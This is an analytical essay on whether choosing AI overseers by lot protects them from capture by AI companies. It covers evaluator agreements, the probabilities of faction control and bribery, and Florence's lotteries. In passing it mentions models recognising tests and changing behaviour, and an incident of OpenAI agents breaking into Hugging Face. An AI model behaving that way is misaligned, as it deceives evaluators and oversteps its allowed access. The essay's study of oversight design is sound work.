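# Random selection and multistage procedures as protection against capture of AI oversight bodies

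## AI oversight bodies, capture and selection by lot

Sortition means choosing people for an office or a panel by lot. Classical Athens filled most of its public offices this way, Venice mixed lotteries with votes to choose its doge for more than five hundred years, and many countries still draw jurors from a list of citizens. One defence of sortition is that a rich litigant or a powerful family cannot pack a panel, or bribe its members in advance, without knowing who will sit on it.

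Advocates of sortition now make the same case for artificial intelligence (AI), where a few companies build systems that could do great harm and a growing number of groups have the job of checking those companies. An AI oversight body is any such group, whether it is a committee of a company's board, an outside organisation that tests models, an expert panel that advises governments, or an assembly of ordinary citizens. These bodies have little else in common, but each checks companies that are far richer than it is and know far more about their own systems, and often the company helped choose who would do the checking.

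### What capture is, and five routes to it

The idea of capture comes from the study of regulation. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries commonly seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. An AI oversight body is captured when it regularly serves the party it oversees, or one faction, instead of the people it exists to protect. A faction is any set of people who act together for one outcome, whether out of conviction, loyalty, career interest or because they were bribed. The captor can therefore be the company being overseen, a rival company, a ministry or a movement of sincere believers.

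The word "regularly" matters, because a body that sides with a company may simply be right. One example comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) examines how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, judged the danger from AI that automates AI research. METR agreed that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The agreement gives no reason to suspect capture, and METR's dissent on the threshold is mildly reassuring.

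But an outsider who reads only a verdict can't separate honest agreement from capture, and this is where it starts to matter who picked the reviewer. Suppose ten firms are able to test a model. Three of them pass every model they see; the other seven pass safe models and fail unsafe ones. A reader starts out thinking the model as likely to be unsafe as safe. If the company knows which three firms are lenient and hires one of them, a pass is worthless and the reader should stay at 50 percent. If a lottery picks the firm, an unsafe model passes three times in ten and a safe one passes every time, so after a pass the reader should think

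$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.3}{0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.23$$

(The figures are invented, and the example depends on the company being able to tell the lenient firms from the strict ones.) An honest company also has reason to care how the firm is chosen, because a reader who cannot check why it hired a particular firm has to give less weight to a pass, even if the model deserved it.

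Choosing the reviewer is only one way to get a friendly body. There are at least five:

1. Choosing the members. Whoever appoints the checkers has no need to bribe them, and can look for people who already agree.
2. Rewarding or threatening the members, with fees, job offers and renewed contracts on one side and dismissal or exclusion on the other.
3. Controlling their information, so that honest people reach the wrong conclusion from what they have.
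4. Setting their agenda, so that they spend their time on questions with comfortable answers.
5. Ignoring their findings. The body can stay perfectly independent in this case, and it makes no difference.

The AI industry already has examples of this sort of leverage, though leverage falls short of capture. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, which experts consider a threat to the reviewers' independence, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Companies can also refuse a review. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, as Ruberry reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

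Rewards can be very large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, and OpenAI later took it on as one of its outside assessors. The refusal speaks well of Goodfire, but disclosure does not remove the incentive created by a possible sale on that scale. METR, by contrast, is funded by donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones. It does use a significant quantity of free tokens (metered units of access to a model) from the companies. This is a much weaker tie, but it still gives the companies some leverage because they could stop providing the tokens.

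Control over information may be the most effective means of capture, since it works even on people who cannot be bought. Outside testers have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. A company may use a model internally long before release, and some of the worst failures could happen then. Much of the risk also lies in the procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where it runs. And a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. Apollo, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI systems, adds that tests of a final version could not have caught the summer 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, because the trouble arose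 much earlier in development. According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported tests on earlier versions since the launch of GPT-4. That answers part of the complaint, but a tester with an early version still cannot see the company's monitors or what its staff do when one raises an alarm.

A lottery addresses some items on this list better than others. It deals directly with appointment by taking the choice of members away from whoever would otherwise make it, provided that the same people don't also decide whose names go into the draw. It also deals with part of the trade in rewards and threats. Before the draw, a company that wants to buy a panel must either buy a large share of the people who might sit on it or wait until the members are drawn. Members chosen by lot owe nobody for their seats, and if the next panel comes from a fresh draw, they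 don't need to please anyone to be reappointed. Once their names are known, however, the company can offer them jobs or withdraw access just as it could with appointed members.

Choosing members by lot does not directly stop a company from controlling an oversight body's information, setting its agenda or disregarding it, and it might even make the information problem worse. An expert appointed by the company may be too friendly to it, but knows which documents to ask for. A citizen drawn from the electoral roll depends heavily on whoever prepares the briefing, and the people best able to prepare one on AI training runs tend to work for the company.

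### Who picks the members now

Company boards and trusts are the oversight bodies closest to the decisions. Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 as a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of Anthropic's directors and, in time, a majority. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

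OpenAI's counterpart is its Safety and Security Committee, which can hold back the release of a model. The board created it in May 2024 with the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. Altman left the committee that September, when the board made it independent under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Its members are directors of OpenAI, and the existing directors choose new ones.

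Meta's Oversight Board is a useful comparison because Meta did more than most companies to make it independent, although the board rules on disputed Facebook and Instagram posts and has no AI safety role. The board has a charter, and a separate trust funds it. Even so, Meta chose the first co-chairs, chose the other early members jointly with them, and appointed the trustees who formally confirm all members. A committee of the board now selects new candidates. The board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its policy advice does not, so a company can set aside the broader recommendations of even a well-insulated body.

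In all three cases, the company or its board chose the first members, and insiders have chosen or will choose the later ones. This protects a body from a company that later wants more compliant overseers. It also preserves the original choice, because people tend to pick successors who resemble them. Outsiders cannot tell which effect is larger. Some writers have proposed lotteries for AI ethics boards for similar reasons.

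By contrast, governments choose the members of official expert panels. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission selects a scientific panel of independent experts, who must have current expertise and be independent of any provider of AI systems. The panel can alert the EU's AI Office to a dangerous general-purpose model, and the office decides how to respond. The United Nations General Assembly established its own scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The Secretary-General recommends forty people from an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation.

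AI companies have no vote in either procedure, but they may still influence it, because many of the people who understand the newest models have worked for these companies or taken their research money. For the same reason, the EU's independence rule has to exclude some of the best-qualified people. Governments also have interests of their own. A state that wants its domestic AI industry to succeed, or a rival's to struggle, has good reason to care who sits on such a panel.

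Of the four kinds, only citizens' assemblies already use a lottery routinely. An organiser invites people at random, draws a group that resembles the population, gives it expert briefings and asks for recommendations. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, cite an OECD count of close to 600 such deliberations in twenty years. AI companies have also shown interest. Meta ran "community forums" in which some 6,000 randomly selected users discussed rules on bullying in its virtual worlds, but Meta chose the topic and decided what to do with the answers.

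### The evaluator agreements of autumn 2026

Outside evaluators are the fourth kind, and their terms have changed the fastest. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. By mid-October, two people familiar with the talks had told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they were concerned about trade secrets. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Another source said that what a company regards as its crucial intellectual property is often what a reader needs to know to judge how risky a model is.

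Anthropic published its approach on October 15. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), an evaluator needs expertise and independence. To be independent, it cannot hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. A team from METR was to have access similar to an employee's. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture were also working as evaluators, and the company was in early talks with others.

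*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report that quotes Anthropic at length, describes METR's arrangement. Six METR researchers get company laptops, desks and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk staff, and Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

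These terms are a real change from the earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published five days after the announcement, presented METR's work under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only small changes in response to Anthropic's comments. The effect of a veto is still hard to judge from published reviews, because blocked reviews never appear and an evaluator who knows about the veto may write with it in mind.

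In practice the redaction right has been broader than the October wording suggests. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. METR could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing and roughly how much, but they have to take the conclusions largely on trust, which again depends on who chose METR.

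Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station resident examiners inside the largest banks. The two are similar in that the outsiders get desks and laptops, but they differ in appointment, because a bank doesn't select its examiners and can't decline to have them back.

OpenAI followed on November 16. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with an agreed scope: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour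 in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and will set its own priorities within it. That gives METR a fair amount of freedom, but OpenAI had to agree to the scope, which excludes problems in other runs. Goodfire's findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, which to Mowshowitz looks a lot like contract work.

Altman had promised employee-level access. The assessors get some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the pilot much more restrictive than the promise. Mowshowitz agrees, but he calls the four assessors good picks and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do any of this.

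OpenAI lets the assessors publish independently, but it can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, are the most specific. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential material, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that. So if an employee tells an assessor about a problem that left no documents behind, the public may learn only that OpenAI would not confirm something.

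A lottery would change almost none of this. An evaluator chosen by lot that signed Apollo's contract would face the same redactions and the same attestation rule. But the company would no longer decide whom to invite, so the evaluator would have less reason to worry about being invited back. Even this change would require the company to agree, or be legally obliged, to admit whoever was drawn. There would also have to be enough qualified organisations to draw from, and a ban on serving two companies at once would shrink an already small pool.

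### Three ways to use a lot

"Choosing by lot" can mean three quite different procedures. Imagine a public authority that wants an independent check on a new model.

The appointing authority could choose the review board by lot, drawing nine members from a pool of, say, two hundred qualified people. Juries and citizens' assemblies work this way. The draw removes almost all of the appointer's discretion, but it also means the appointer can't favor the most able people in the pool.

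An oversight body could assign cases by lot without changing how its members are chosen. Suppose there are twelve accredited evaluators, all selected in the ordinary way, and a draw decides which one evaluates a given model. Some courts assign cases to judges this way. The company can't choose the evaluator it likes best, and an evaluator can't win more work from the company by being lenient. The draw also preserves expertise, because it doesn't change who is accredited. But if most of the twelve already favor the industry, the evaluator drawn usually will too.

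A lottery could instead select electors, who then choose the board. For example, thirty scientists could be drawn from a pool of several hundred, meet, and vote on who should sit on it. Venice used repeated rounds of lots and votes in its elections. The vote lets the electors judge candidates' competence, and anyone who wants to influence the result has little time to find out whose vote to court. However, the procedure is more complicated, and electors may still prefer people like themselves. For a body such as Anthropic's trust, where sitting trustees now elect new ones, drawing electors by lot would be a smaller change than drawing the board itself.

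An authority can combine selection methods in a multistage procedure, which has several rounds and usually alternates lots with votes or nominations. The extra rounds are mostly there to make the outcome harder to arrange in advance.

### The claim that sortition shields AI governance

Antoine Vergne's *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* makes the plainest case for choosing AI overseers by lot. It replies to a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who fear that once AI can do most human work, powerful people will lose their reasons to invest in everyone else. Vergne finds their proposals for democracy too conventional and wants standing citizens' assemblies to oversee advanced AI. Separate juries would handle safety, the economic transition, rights and the global commons. Another jury would settle conflicts among them, and an open ledger would record every hearing, vote and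 expert brief. Vergne argues that random selection "delivers diversity, shields against capture" and keeps pace with the technology.

Vergne's main evidence is France's Citizens' Convention for Climate of 2019 and 2020, in which 150 people met over seven long weekends and produced 149 proposals. The essay also cites ten European panels, which together included about 2,000 randomly selected citizens. These examples show that ordinary people can work through a hard subject in a reasonable time. They don't show what happens when a company with billions of dollars at stake tries to influence such a panel, and the essay doesn't explain how random selection would protect it. Vergne also reports that more than 60 percent of the French proposals have become policy. Even by that count, up to 40 percent have not, and no method of selecting the 150 members could have changed that.

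People can support citizens' panels on AI for reasons other than preventing capture. Landemore and colleagues want a global assembly on AI alongside local ones because random selection brings in a wide range of experience and yields recommendations that people are more likely to accept. They make no claim about capture. They would also leave the design and organisation of the process to groups that include leaders in AI, which would give the industry a say over the agenda and information even if the organisers drew the members fairly.

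The claim that selection by lot protects an oversight body from capture needs its own test, and it has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that a company's allies are less likely to control the body if members are drawn by lot than if the company picks them. This is very likely true, because a company with a free choice can appoint as many allies as it likes. It does depend on the pool, since if everyone in it holds shares in the company, every draw will produce a panel of shareholders. The strong version is that a body drawn by lot stays independent. That can be true only if something other than the lottery stops the company from influencing members through briefings, agendas and job offers, and from ignoring the body's conclusions.

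## How a lottery changes a faction's chance of control

The protection a lottery gives a panel can partly be calculated. If forty of the two hundred people qualified for the nine-member review board would side with the company whatever the evidence, letting the company choose the board would allow it to fill every seat with them. A lottery would give them 1.8 seats on average, so the company would need luck to get the five that make a majority.

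### The calculation

The lottery takes nine names without putting any back. The chance that exactly $x$ of them belong to the faction follows the hypergeometric distribution:

$$P(X = x) = \frac{\binom{K}{x}\binom{N-K}{n-x}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

Here $N$ is the size of the pool (200), $K$ is the number of faction members in it (40) and $n$ is the size of the panel (9). The symbol $\binom{K}{x}$ is the number of different groups of $x$ people that can be formed from $K$ people. The numerator is the number of panels with exactly $x$ faction members, and the denominator is the number of all possible panels. *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge* (Molinari, 2018) uses the same formula to calculate a minority's chance of winning an election decided by electors drawn by lot.

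Adding up the results for five, six, seven, eight and nine faction members gives the chance of a majority, which is 1.7 percent.

In a very large pool, taking out one name hardly changes the odds for the next, and the simpler binomial formula is close enough. If $p$ is the faction's share of the pool and $t$ is the number of seats it needs, then

$$P(X \ge t) \approx \sum_{x=t}^{n} \binom{n}{x} p^x (1-p)^{n-x}$$

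With $p = 0.2$ this gives 2.0 percent. This is slightly too high for the pool of two hundred because the formula ignores that each faction member drawn leaves fewer in the pool. According to *How to generate a fault-resilient network at a lower cost* (2023), the approximation should be accurate when the panel is small and both the pool and the faction are large. A pool of AI specialists might not be large. If it has only twenty people and four are in the faction, the faction can never hold five seats, but the binomial formula still gives 2 percent.

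### Larger panels and larger factions

With a large pool, a faction with 40 percent of the names gets a majority of nine seats about 27 percent of the time, almost fourteen times as often as a faction with 20 percent. Enlarging the panel to 25 members, where a majority is 13 seats, cuts the chance of control to about 0.04 percent for the smaller faction but only to 15 percent for the larger one.

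When a faction holds more than half the pool, a larger panel increases its chance of control. A faction with 60 percent of the pool wins a majority of nine seats 73 percent of the time and a majority of 25 seats 85 percent of the time, because a larger sample tends to resemble the pool more closely. Schuh (2026), in *Accord*, found the same reversal when designing an online arbitration system with randomly drawn jurors. Moving from three jurors to 31 cuts a 40 percent faction's chance of control from 35 to 13 percent, but raises a 60 percent faction's chance from 65 to 87 percent.

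The same formula gives the chance that a panel of honest jurors reaches the right verdict. Schuh calculates that if each juror independently has a 55 percent chance of being right, a majority of three is right 57 percent of the time and a majority of 31 is right 71 percent of the time. If misleading evidence pushes each juror's chance below 50 percent, adding jurors makes the wrong verdict more likely. A company that controls the briefing could therefore have a better chance of misleading a large panel than a small one.

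Nobody knows the faction's true share of the pool in advance, and using an average estimate can badly understate the chance of capture. Suppose a designer thinks the pool is equally likely to contain no company loyalists or 40 percent. The average is 20 percent, and a known share of 20 percent would give the loyalists a 2 percent chance of capturing a nine-member panel. But a 40 percent share would give them a 27 percent chance, so under the designer's estimate the chance of capture is half of that, or about 13 percent.

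When a panel is very large, a faction's chance of controlling it rises steeply over a narrow range of the faction's share of the pool. Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared financial ledger), relies on votes from nearly a million "validators", participants who have put down a deposit. Roughly every 27 hours it draws a panel of 512 validators, and phones and digital wallets accept whatever 342 of them sign. *How Many Keys Must a Quantum Computer Break* (2026) calculates that an attacker with half the deposits would have about a $10^{-14}$ chance of controlling a given panel. At 60 percent of the deposits the chance is about one in 1,100, and at two thirds it is one half. The draw itself behaves as the formula predicts. A group of large depositors that should have held 198 seats, give or take 11, held 193.

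### Requiring more than a majority

If a large panel isn't practical, a designer can require a supermajority instead. When a decision takes seven votes out of nine, the 20 percent faction has enough seats to force one through only about 0.03 percent of the time, which is slightly better protection than a simple majority on a panel of 25. But any three members can then block a decision, and the faction holds three or more seats about 26 percent of the time.

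| Rule | Faction has 20% of the pool | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine members, five needed to control | 2.0% | 27% | 73% |
| 25 members, 13 needed to control | 0.04% | 15% | 85% |
| Nine members, seven needed to control | 0.03% | 2.5% | 23% |
| Nine members, three needed to block | 26% | 77% | 97% |

A company under AI oversight may only want to stop an adverse finding. If seven of nine panel members must agree that a model is dangerous, three sympathetic members can block the finding. If seven must instead agree that the model is safe enough to release, the company needs all seven votes, and three opponents (who might work for a rival) can hold up the release. A supermajority rule therefore mostly protects the default that applies when the panel fails to agree, so the designer has to settle that default before choosing the threshold.

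A faction can still gain a veto when the pool is small. The four loyalists in a pool of twenty could never win a majority of the nine seats, but they would win at least three, enough for a veto, in about 22 percent of draws.

Computer scientists run into the same drawback when they choose committee sizes. *Towards Scaling Blockchain Systems via Sharding* (2018) calculates how large a committee must be to keep the risk of failure below about one in a million when attackers hold a quarter of the machines in a network. If it takes half the members to break the committee, 80 members are enough. If a third can break it, the committee needs more than 600, because a quarter is much closer to a third than to a half and a smaller chance deviation is enough to give attackers the share they need.

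Attendance rules can create another veto. In Schuh's system, a verdict counts only if two thirds of the jurors reveal their votes, so a group larger than a third can block a verdict by staying silent. The system fines jurors who don't reveal their votes, and after several failed attempts it refunds the fees without a ruling. An AI review board with a similar quorum would need its own way to handle members who don't turn up.

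### Many draws

A 2 percent risk sounds tolerable for one panel. If a regulator draws a new nine-member panel for each of 50 models, though, the chance that the 20 percent faction controls at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0196)^{50} \approx 0.63$$

A faction can wait for a lucky draw. Florence drew a new nine-man government every two months. One of these governments exiled Cosimo de' Medici in 1433, and another recalled him in 1434.

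More draws therefore require stronger protection. *Holdout SGD* (2020), which uses random committees to protect the training of machine-learning models, chooses a committee size that keeps the combined risk over all rounds below a set limit. It adds up the risks of the separate draws, which slightly overstates the total when each risk is small. By the same method, keeping the total risk over 50 panels below 1 percent requires about 29 members per panel against a 20 percent faction and roughly 300 against a 40 percent one.

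Drawing one board to judge all 50 models would bring the chance of any capture back to 2 percent, but a captured board would then decide every case. On average, the faction would control about one decision in 50 whether one board judges every model or a new board is drawn for each. A standing board looks better if a single wrong release could be disastrous, though it also gives the company far longer to try to influence members whose identities it knows.

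A company that can withdraw a model and resubmit it to a new panel gets an extra draw each time it does so. If 40 percent of the pool is on its side, it has a 61 percent chance of getting a friendly majority at least once in three attempts. A simple remedy is to send the resubmitted model back to the original panel.

Designers can also calculate the risk for the wrong group. According to eth2book's *Part 2*, a technical guide to Ethereum, an attacker with a third of the validators has about a 6 in a million billion chance of taking two thirds of the seats in an ordinary committee of 128, the minimum size. But a random group of about 16 representatives collects each committee's votes, and if all of them are dishonest, they can leave out the honest members' votes (Avarikioti, Neiheiser and colleagues, 2026, *Wonderboom*). The chance of an all-dishonest group is about 1.45 in 100,000 for each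 committee, but Ethereum has at least 460,800 committees a day, so the chance of at least one such group in a day is 99.87 percent.

A human panel can have the same weakness. Suppose a panel of 25 delegates its report to three members chosen by lot. A 20 percent faction almost never controls the full panel, but it has at least two of the three drafters about 10 percent of the time. If the other members mostly sign what the drafters write, the faction's chance of controlling the report is also about 10 percent.

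### The price of a panel, before and after the draw

So far the faction has had a fixed number of supporters. A rich company can try to buy more.

Bribing people before the draw is expensive because most of them will never serve. For a 95 percent chance of a majority on a nine-member panel, the company needs to bribe about three quarters of the pool, or 150 of the 200 people. An extra bribe changes the result only if the lottery picks that person, which happens 4.5 percent of the time, and the other eight members split four to four, which happens in little more than a quarter of cases at most. One early bribe therefore adds at most a little over one percentage point to the company's chance of a majority.

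Molinari argues that when everyone votes in an election, a few people switching sides near the winning threshold can change the result, so their votes are worth a lot to a briber. If electors are drawn by lot, a faction's chance of winning rises smoothly as it recruits people, and no small group is worth a large bribe. Unenumerated's *Unpredictable elections* (2008) and *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) also treat unpredictability as an obstacle to bribery.

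After the draw, a faction can gain control with five bribes. Decentralized Thoughts (2023), a blog on distributed computing, warns that an attacker who can wait for the result may find it easy to corrupt an entire small committee.

The later cost may be less than five full-price bribes. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) models a committee whose members all dislike a proposal, though only each member knows how much. In its example, the dislike is worth between 0 and 1 to each of three members, and two votes pass the proposal. To be certain of two votes, a briber must offer two members 1 each, for a total of 2. Bribing all three members costs slightly more than 8/27 each, or about 0.89 in total. This is cheaper because each member can see that the other two also have offers, and so has less reason to think that refusing would stop the proposal.

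In the main model, when all bribes are equal, the cheapest way to capture a nine-member panel that needs five votes is to bribe at least seven members. The total cost rises less than proportionally as the panel and the voting threshold grow together. The buyer in the model announces its offers publicly, which a real briber would rarely dare to do. But a company known for giving generous consulting work to friendly reviewers could perhaps get a similar effect without an explicit offer.

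*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that an outsider who can reward decisive votes differently can control a committee at no cost. The outsider promises a large payment to anyone whose vote is decisive and almost nothing to the rest. If everyone goes along with it, the majority is so large that no single vote decides the outcome, and the outsider never owes the large payment. A secret ballot makes this harder, because the outsider needs to know how people voted.

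Appeals to larger panels can raise the price of bribery again. Schuh's system starts with three jurors and allows appeals to panels of 7, 15 and 31. To keep a false verdict in place through every round, an attacker has to bribe a majority of each panel, which means two, four, eight and sixteen jurors, or 30 in all. The attacker could instead pay the losing side not to appeal. In AI oversight even that payment may be unnecessary, because a company that gets a lenient verdict won't contest it and the public often has no right to.

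### When the assumptions fail

The figures treat each seat as a separate draw, so they would be too low if the lottery picked organisations and each sent several people who voted together. Suppose it picks three evaluators, each with three votes, and 20 percent of the evaluators in the pool favour the company. The company then controls the panel about 10 percent of the time, instead of the 2 percent for nine separate draws. The figures also assume that the faction never persuades anyone. If four loyal members can always persuade one colleague to vote with them, a 20 percent faction's chance of controlling a nine-member panel rises to nearly 9 percent.

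A faction may also be strong enough to change the rules. For decades the French Chamber of Deputies divided its members by lot into eleven groups each year, and each group chose three members of the powerful budget committee. In *Bridging the Gap*, Cirone and Van Coppenolle argue that parliaments adopted such procedures to keep factions from capturing their committees. Under the lottery, younger and middle-class deputies did better at the expense of wealthy elites. Then the parties became more cohesive, and in 1910 the Chamber gave them control of committee assignments. The most cohesive parties were the most likely to support the change.

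Early bribery is expensive only if the membership stays secret until the members have acted. Computer networks can come close to this. In the scheme that Decentralized Thoughts describes, each committee member learns privately that it has been selected, sends one message with proof of its selection, and then gives way to a new committee. An attacker can identify a member only after that member has finished its work.

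An AI review board can't work so quickly, because its members may need weeks to read documents and question staff. The company also has to know whom to let in. The six METR researchers with desks and laptops at Anthropic, for example, could hardly be anonymous to it. Secret voting still offers some protection, but only if members can't prove how they voted. In Schuh's system, a juror can prove their vote to a briber by revealing the code that unlocks the sealed vote.

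## Deciding who goes into the pool

A lottery can only pick from the names entered in it. Suppose that forty of the two hundred people qualified for the nine-member board would always side with the company, and that an official friendly to the company has to cut the two hundred down to a shortlist of thirty. The official could choose eighteen loyalists and twelve independent people, all of them qualified. In a fair draw from that shortlist, the loyalists would win a majority about 77 percent of the time, compared with 1.7 percent if all two hundred names went in.

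### How Florence filled its offices

From 1328 until the 1490s, Florence chose its highest officials by lot, and it kept records good enough to show how one family got control of the list. The Signoria, the nine men who governed the city, served for two months. Two colleges that advised it, of twelve and sixteen men, served for three and four months. The city therefore had 150 seats to fill every year. Belloc, Drago and colleagues (2022), in *Wealth Accumulation and Institutional Capture*, describe the procedure, which had settled into a stable form by 1345:

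1. Neighbourhoods and guilds submitted names to a commission, which approved or rejected each by majority vote. The Florentines called this the scrutiny. The commission consisted of the men then holding the three offices and 80 prominent citizens whom they selected.
2. Officials called *accoppiatori* put the approved names into bags, with separate bags for different offices, neighbourhoods and classes of guild.
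3. A notary drew names from the bags while the current office holders watched.
4. The notary checked whether the man drawn could serve. If he was dead, away from the city, too young or behind on his taxes, the notary drew again.

The final check also kept one family from staying in power. A man who had just served could not return to the same office for twelve months or take another top office for four months, and his relatives had to wait eight months. Officials kept the bags in a locked chest in the sacristy of Santa Croce.

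The scrutiny had much weaker protection. Officeholders chosen by lottery sat on the commission and picked its other 80 members, so they helped decide who could be drawn for office in the future. Florence was supposed to hold a new scrutiny about every five years, but according to Brown University Library's *Brief Historical Overview*, which accompanies its database of Florentine office holders, a group in power could gain by delaying one.

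Florentine governments also interfered with the bags long before the Medici. From about 1387 they drew half of the Signoria members allotted to the major guilds from a special small purse, the *borsellino*, which held the names of men they considered loyal. Reserving even a few seats can greatly increase a faction's chance of control. Suppose a faction has 20 percent of the names in the bags. Its chance of winning a majority is 2 percent if all nine seats are drawn from the bags, but 34 percent if it fills three seats from its own purse, because it then needs only two of the other six.

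### Cosimo's exile and return

In the 1420s Florence fought wars that ordinary taxes couldn't pay for. The city turned to rich citizens for voluntary loans, and Cosimo de' Medici, the head of a banking family, lent at least three times as much as anyone outside his family. He also built a network of families tied to him by marriage, credit and favours.

The older ruling families saw Cosimo de' Medici as a threat. In September 1433, a Signoria that included men close to his main rivals, the Albizzi, had him arrested and banished. But the Albizzi hadn't removed his friends' names from the bags, and the Signoria drawn in August 1434 included several of them. Soon after taking office, it summoned an assembly of citizens, which approved a *balìa*, a temporary commission with special powers. The *balìa* recalled Cosimo on September 29 and then exiled the Albizzi leader, Rinaldo.

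A faction that had just beaten its main opponent lost power within a year because it couldn't control the next few draws. This shows how a lottery can protect against capture, but also how much a faction can gain from a single lucky draw. The new rulers immediately used theirs to hold another scrutiny and have new bags made.

Under the older practice, men who had passed one scrutiny remained eligible after the next, and officials often merged old bags with new ones. A bag could therefore hold the choices of several past commissions, and a faction would have needed to win scrutinies for years to control the whole pool. The Medici got around this by starting from empty bags. The change is visible in the registers, where the number of dead men's names drawn had been rising under the old system and fell sharply once the Medici replaced the bags.

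The *accoppiatori*, who filled the bags, mattered even more. Before 1434 they had strictly followed the scrutiny's decisions. Under the Medici they had wide discretion over which names went into the bags for the Signoria, although the regime did not use this power every year. When an official can choose which ten of a hundred approved men go into a bag, most of the selection happens before the draw.

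The offices, short terms and draws continued throughout, and Cosimo rarely held office. Venice had narrowed its pool openly by making membership of its Great Council largely hereditary, but Cosimo had good reasons to be discreet. The citizens paying the new taxes wanted a share of the offices, and Belloc and colleagues suggest that he would have lost their support and their money if he had seized power openly.

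### What the registers show

If both the list and the draw are fair, names from one family should come up about as often as names from any other. Belloc and colleagues tested this with the registers for 1393 to 1479, which record 34,546 draws for 10,375 terms in office. They compared how often each family's names were drawn with how often everyone else's were, and noted which differences were statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

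Before 1427, few families stood out by coming up unusually often or unusually rarely. Among those whose allegiance historians know, three came up unusually often, and two of these opposed the Medici. Many more families stood out between 1427 and 1456, and every family of known allegiance that came up unusually often was in the Medici network. The same was true from 1457 to 1479, and the families of known allegiance that came up unusually rarely in those years all opposed the Medici.

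With some four hundred families in each period, a 5 percent test should flag about twenty by chance, so the split between the factions is more persuasive than the number of families flagged. The allegiances also come from a single year, 1426, and the middle period includes seven years before Cosimo's return. The biggest limitation for anyone copying the test is that the registers list only the men whose names were drawn. They do not show whom the scrutiny had rejected, so a surname effect could come from either a doctored bag or a doctored draw. What the historians know about the *accoppiatori* suggests that the bags were doctored.

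Belloc and colleagues also asked whether holding office made people richer. Each additional term between 1393 and 1426 was associated with a position about one percentile higher in the city's 1427 real estate ranking. The increase was 2.85 percentiles in the 1457 ranking for each term between 1427 and 1456, and 4.54 percentiles in the 1480 ranking for each term between 1457 and 1479.

These three figures are associations between office and wealth, and only the first and last differ significantly from each other. In the early period, chance decided how often a man's name came up, which made the lottery a natural experiment. Estimated this way, the effect of office on wealth was zero, so the small early association probably reflects the sort of men who got past the final checks. The same method can't establish a cause for the later periods, because the Medici had interfered with the selection.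 Taking account of a man's earlier wealth hardly changed the later figures, which makes it less likely that the Medici were simply picking abler men, but doesn't rule it out completely.

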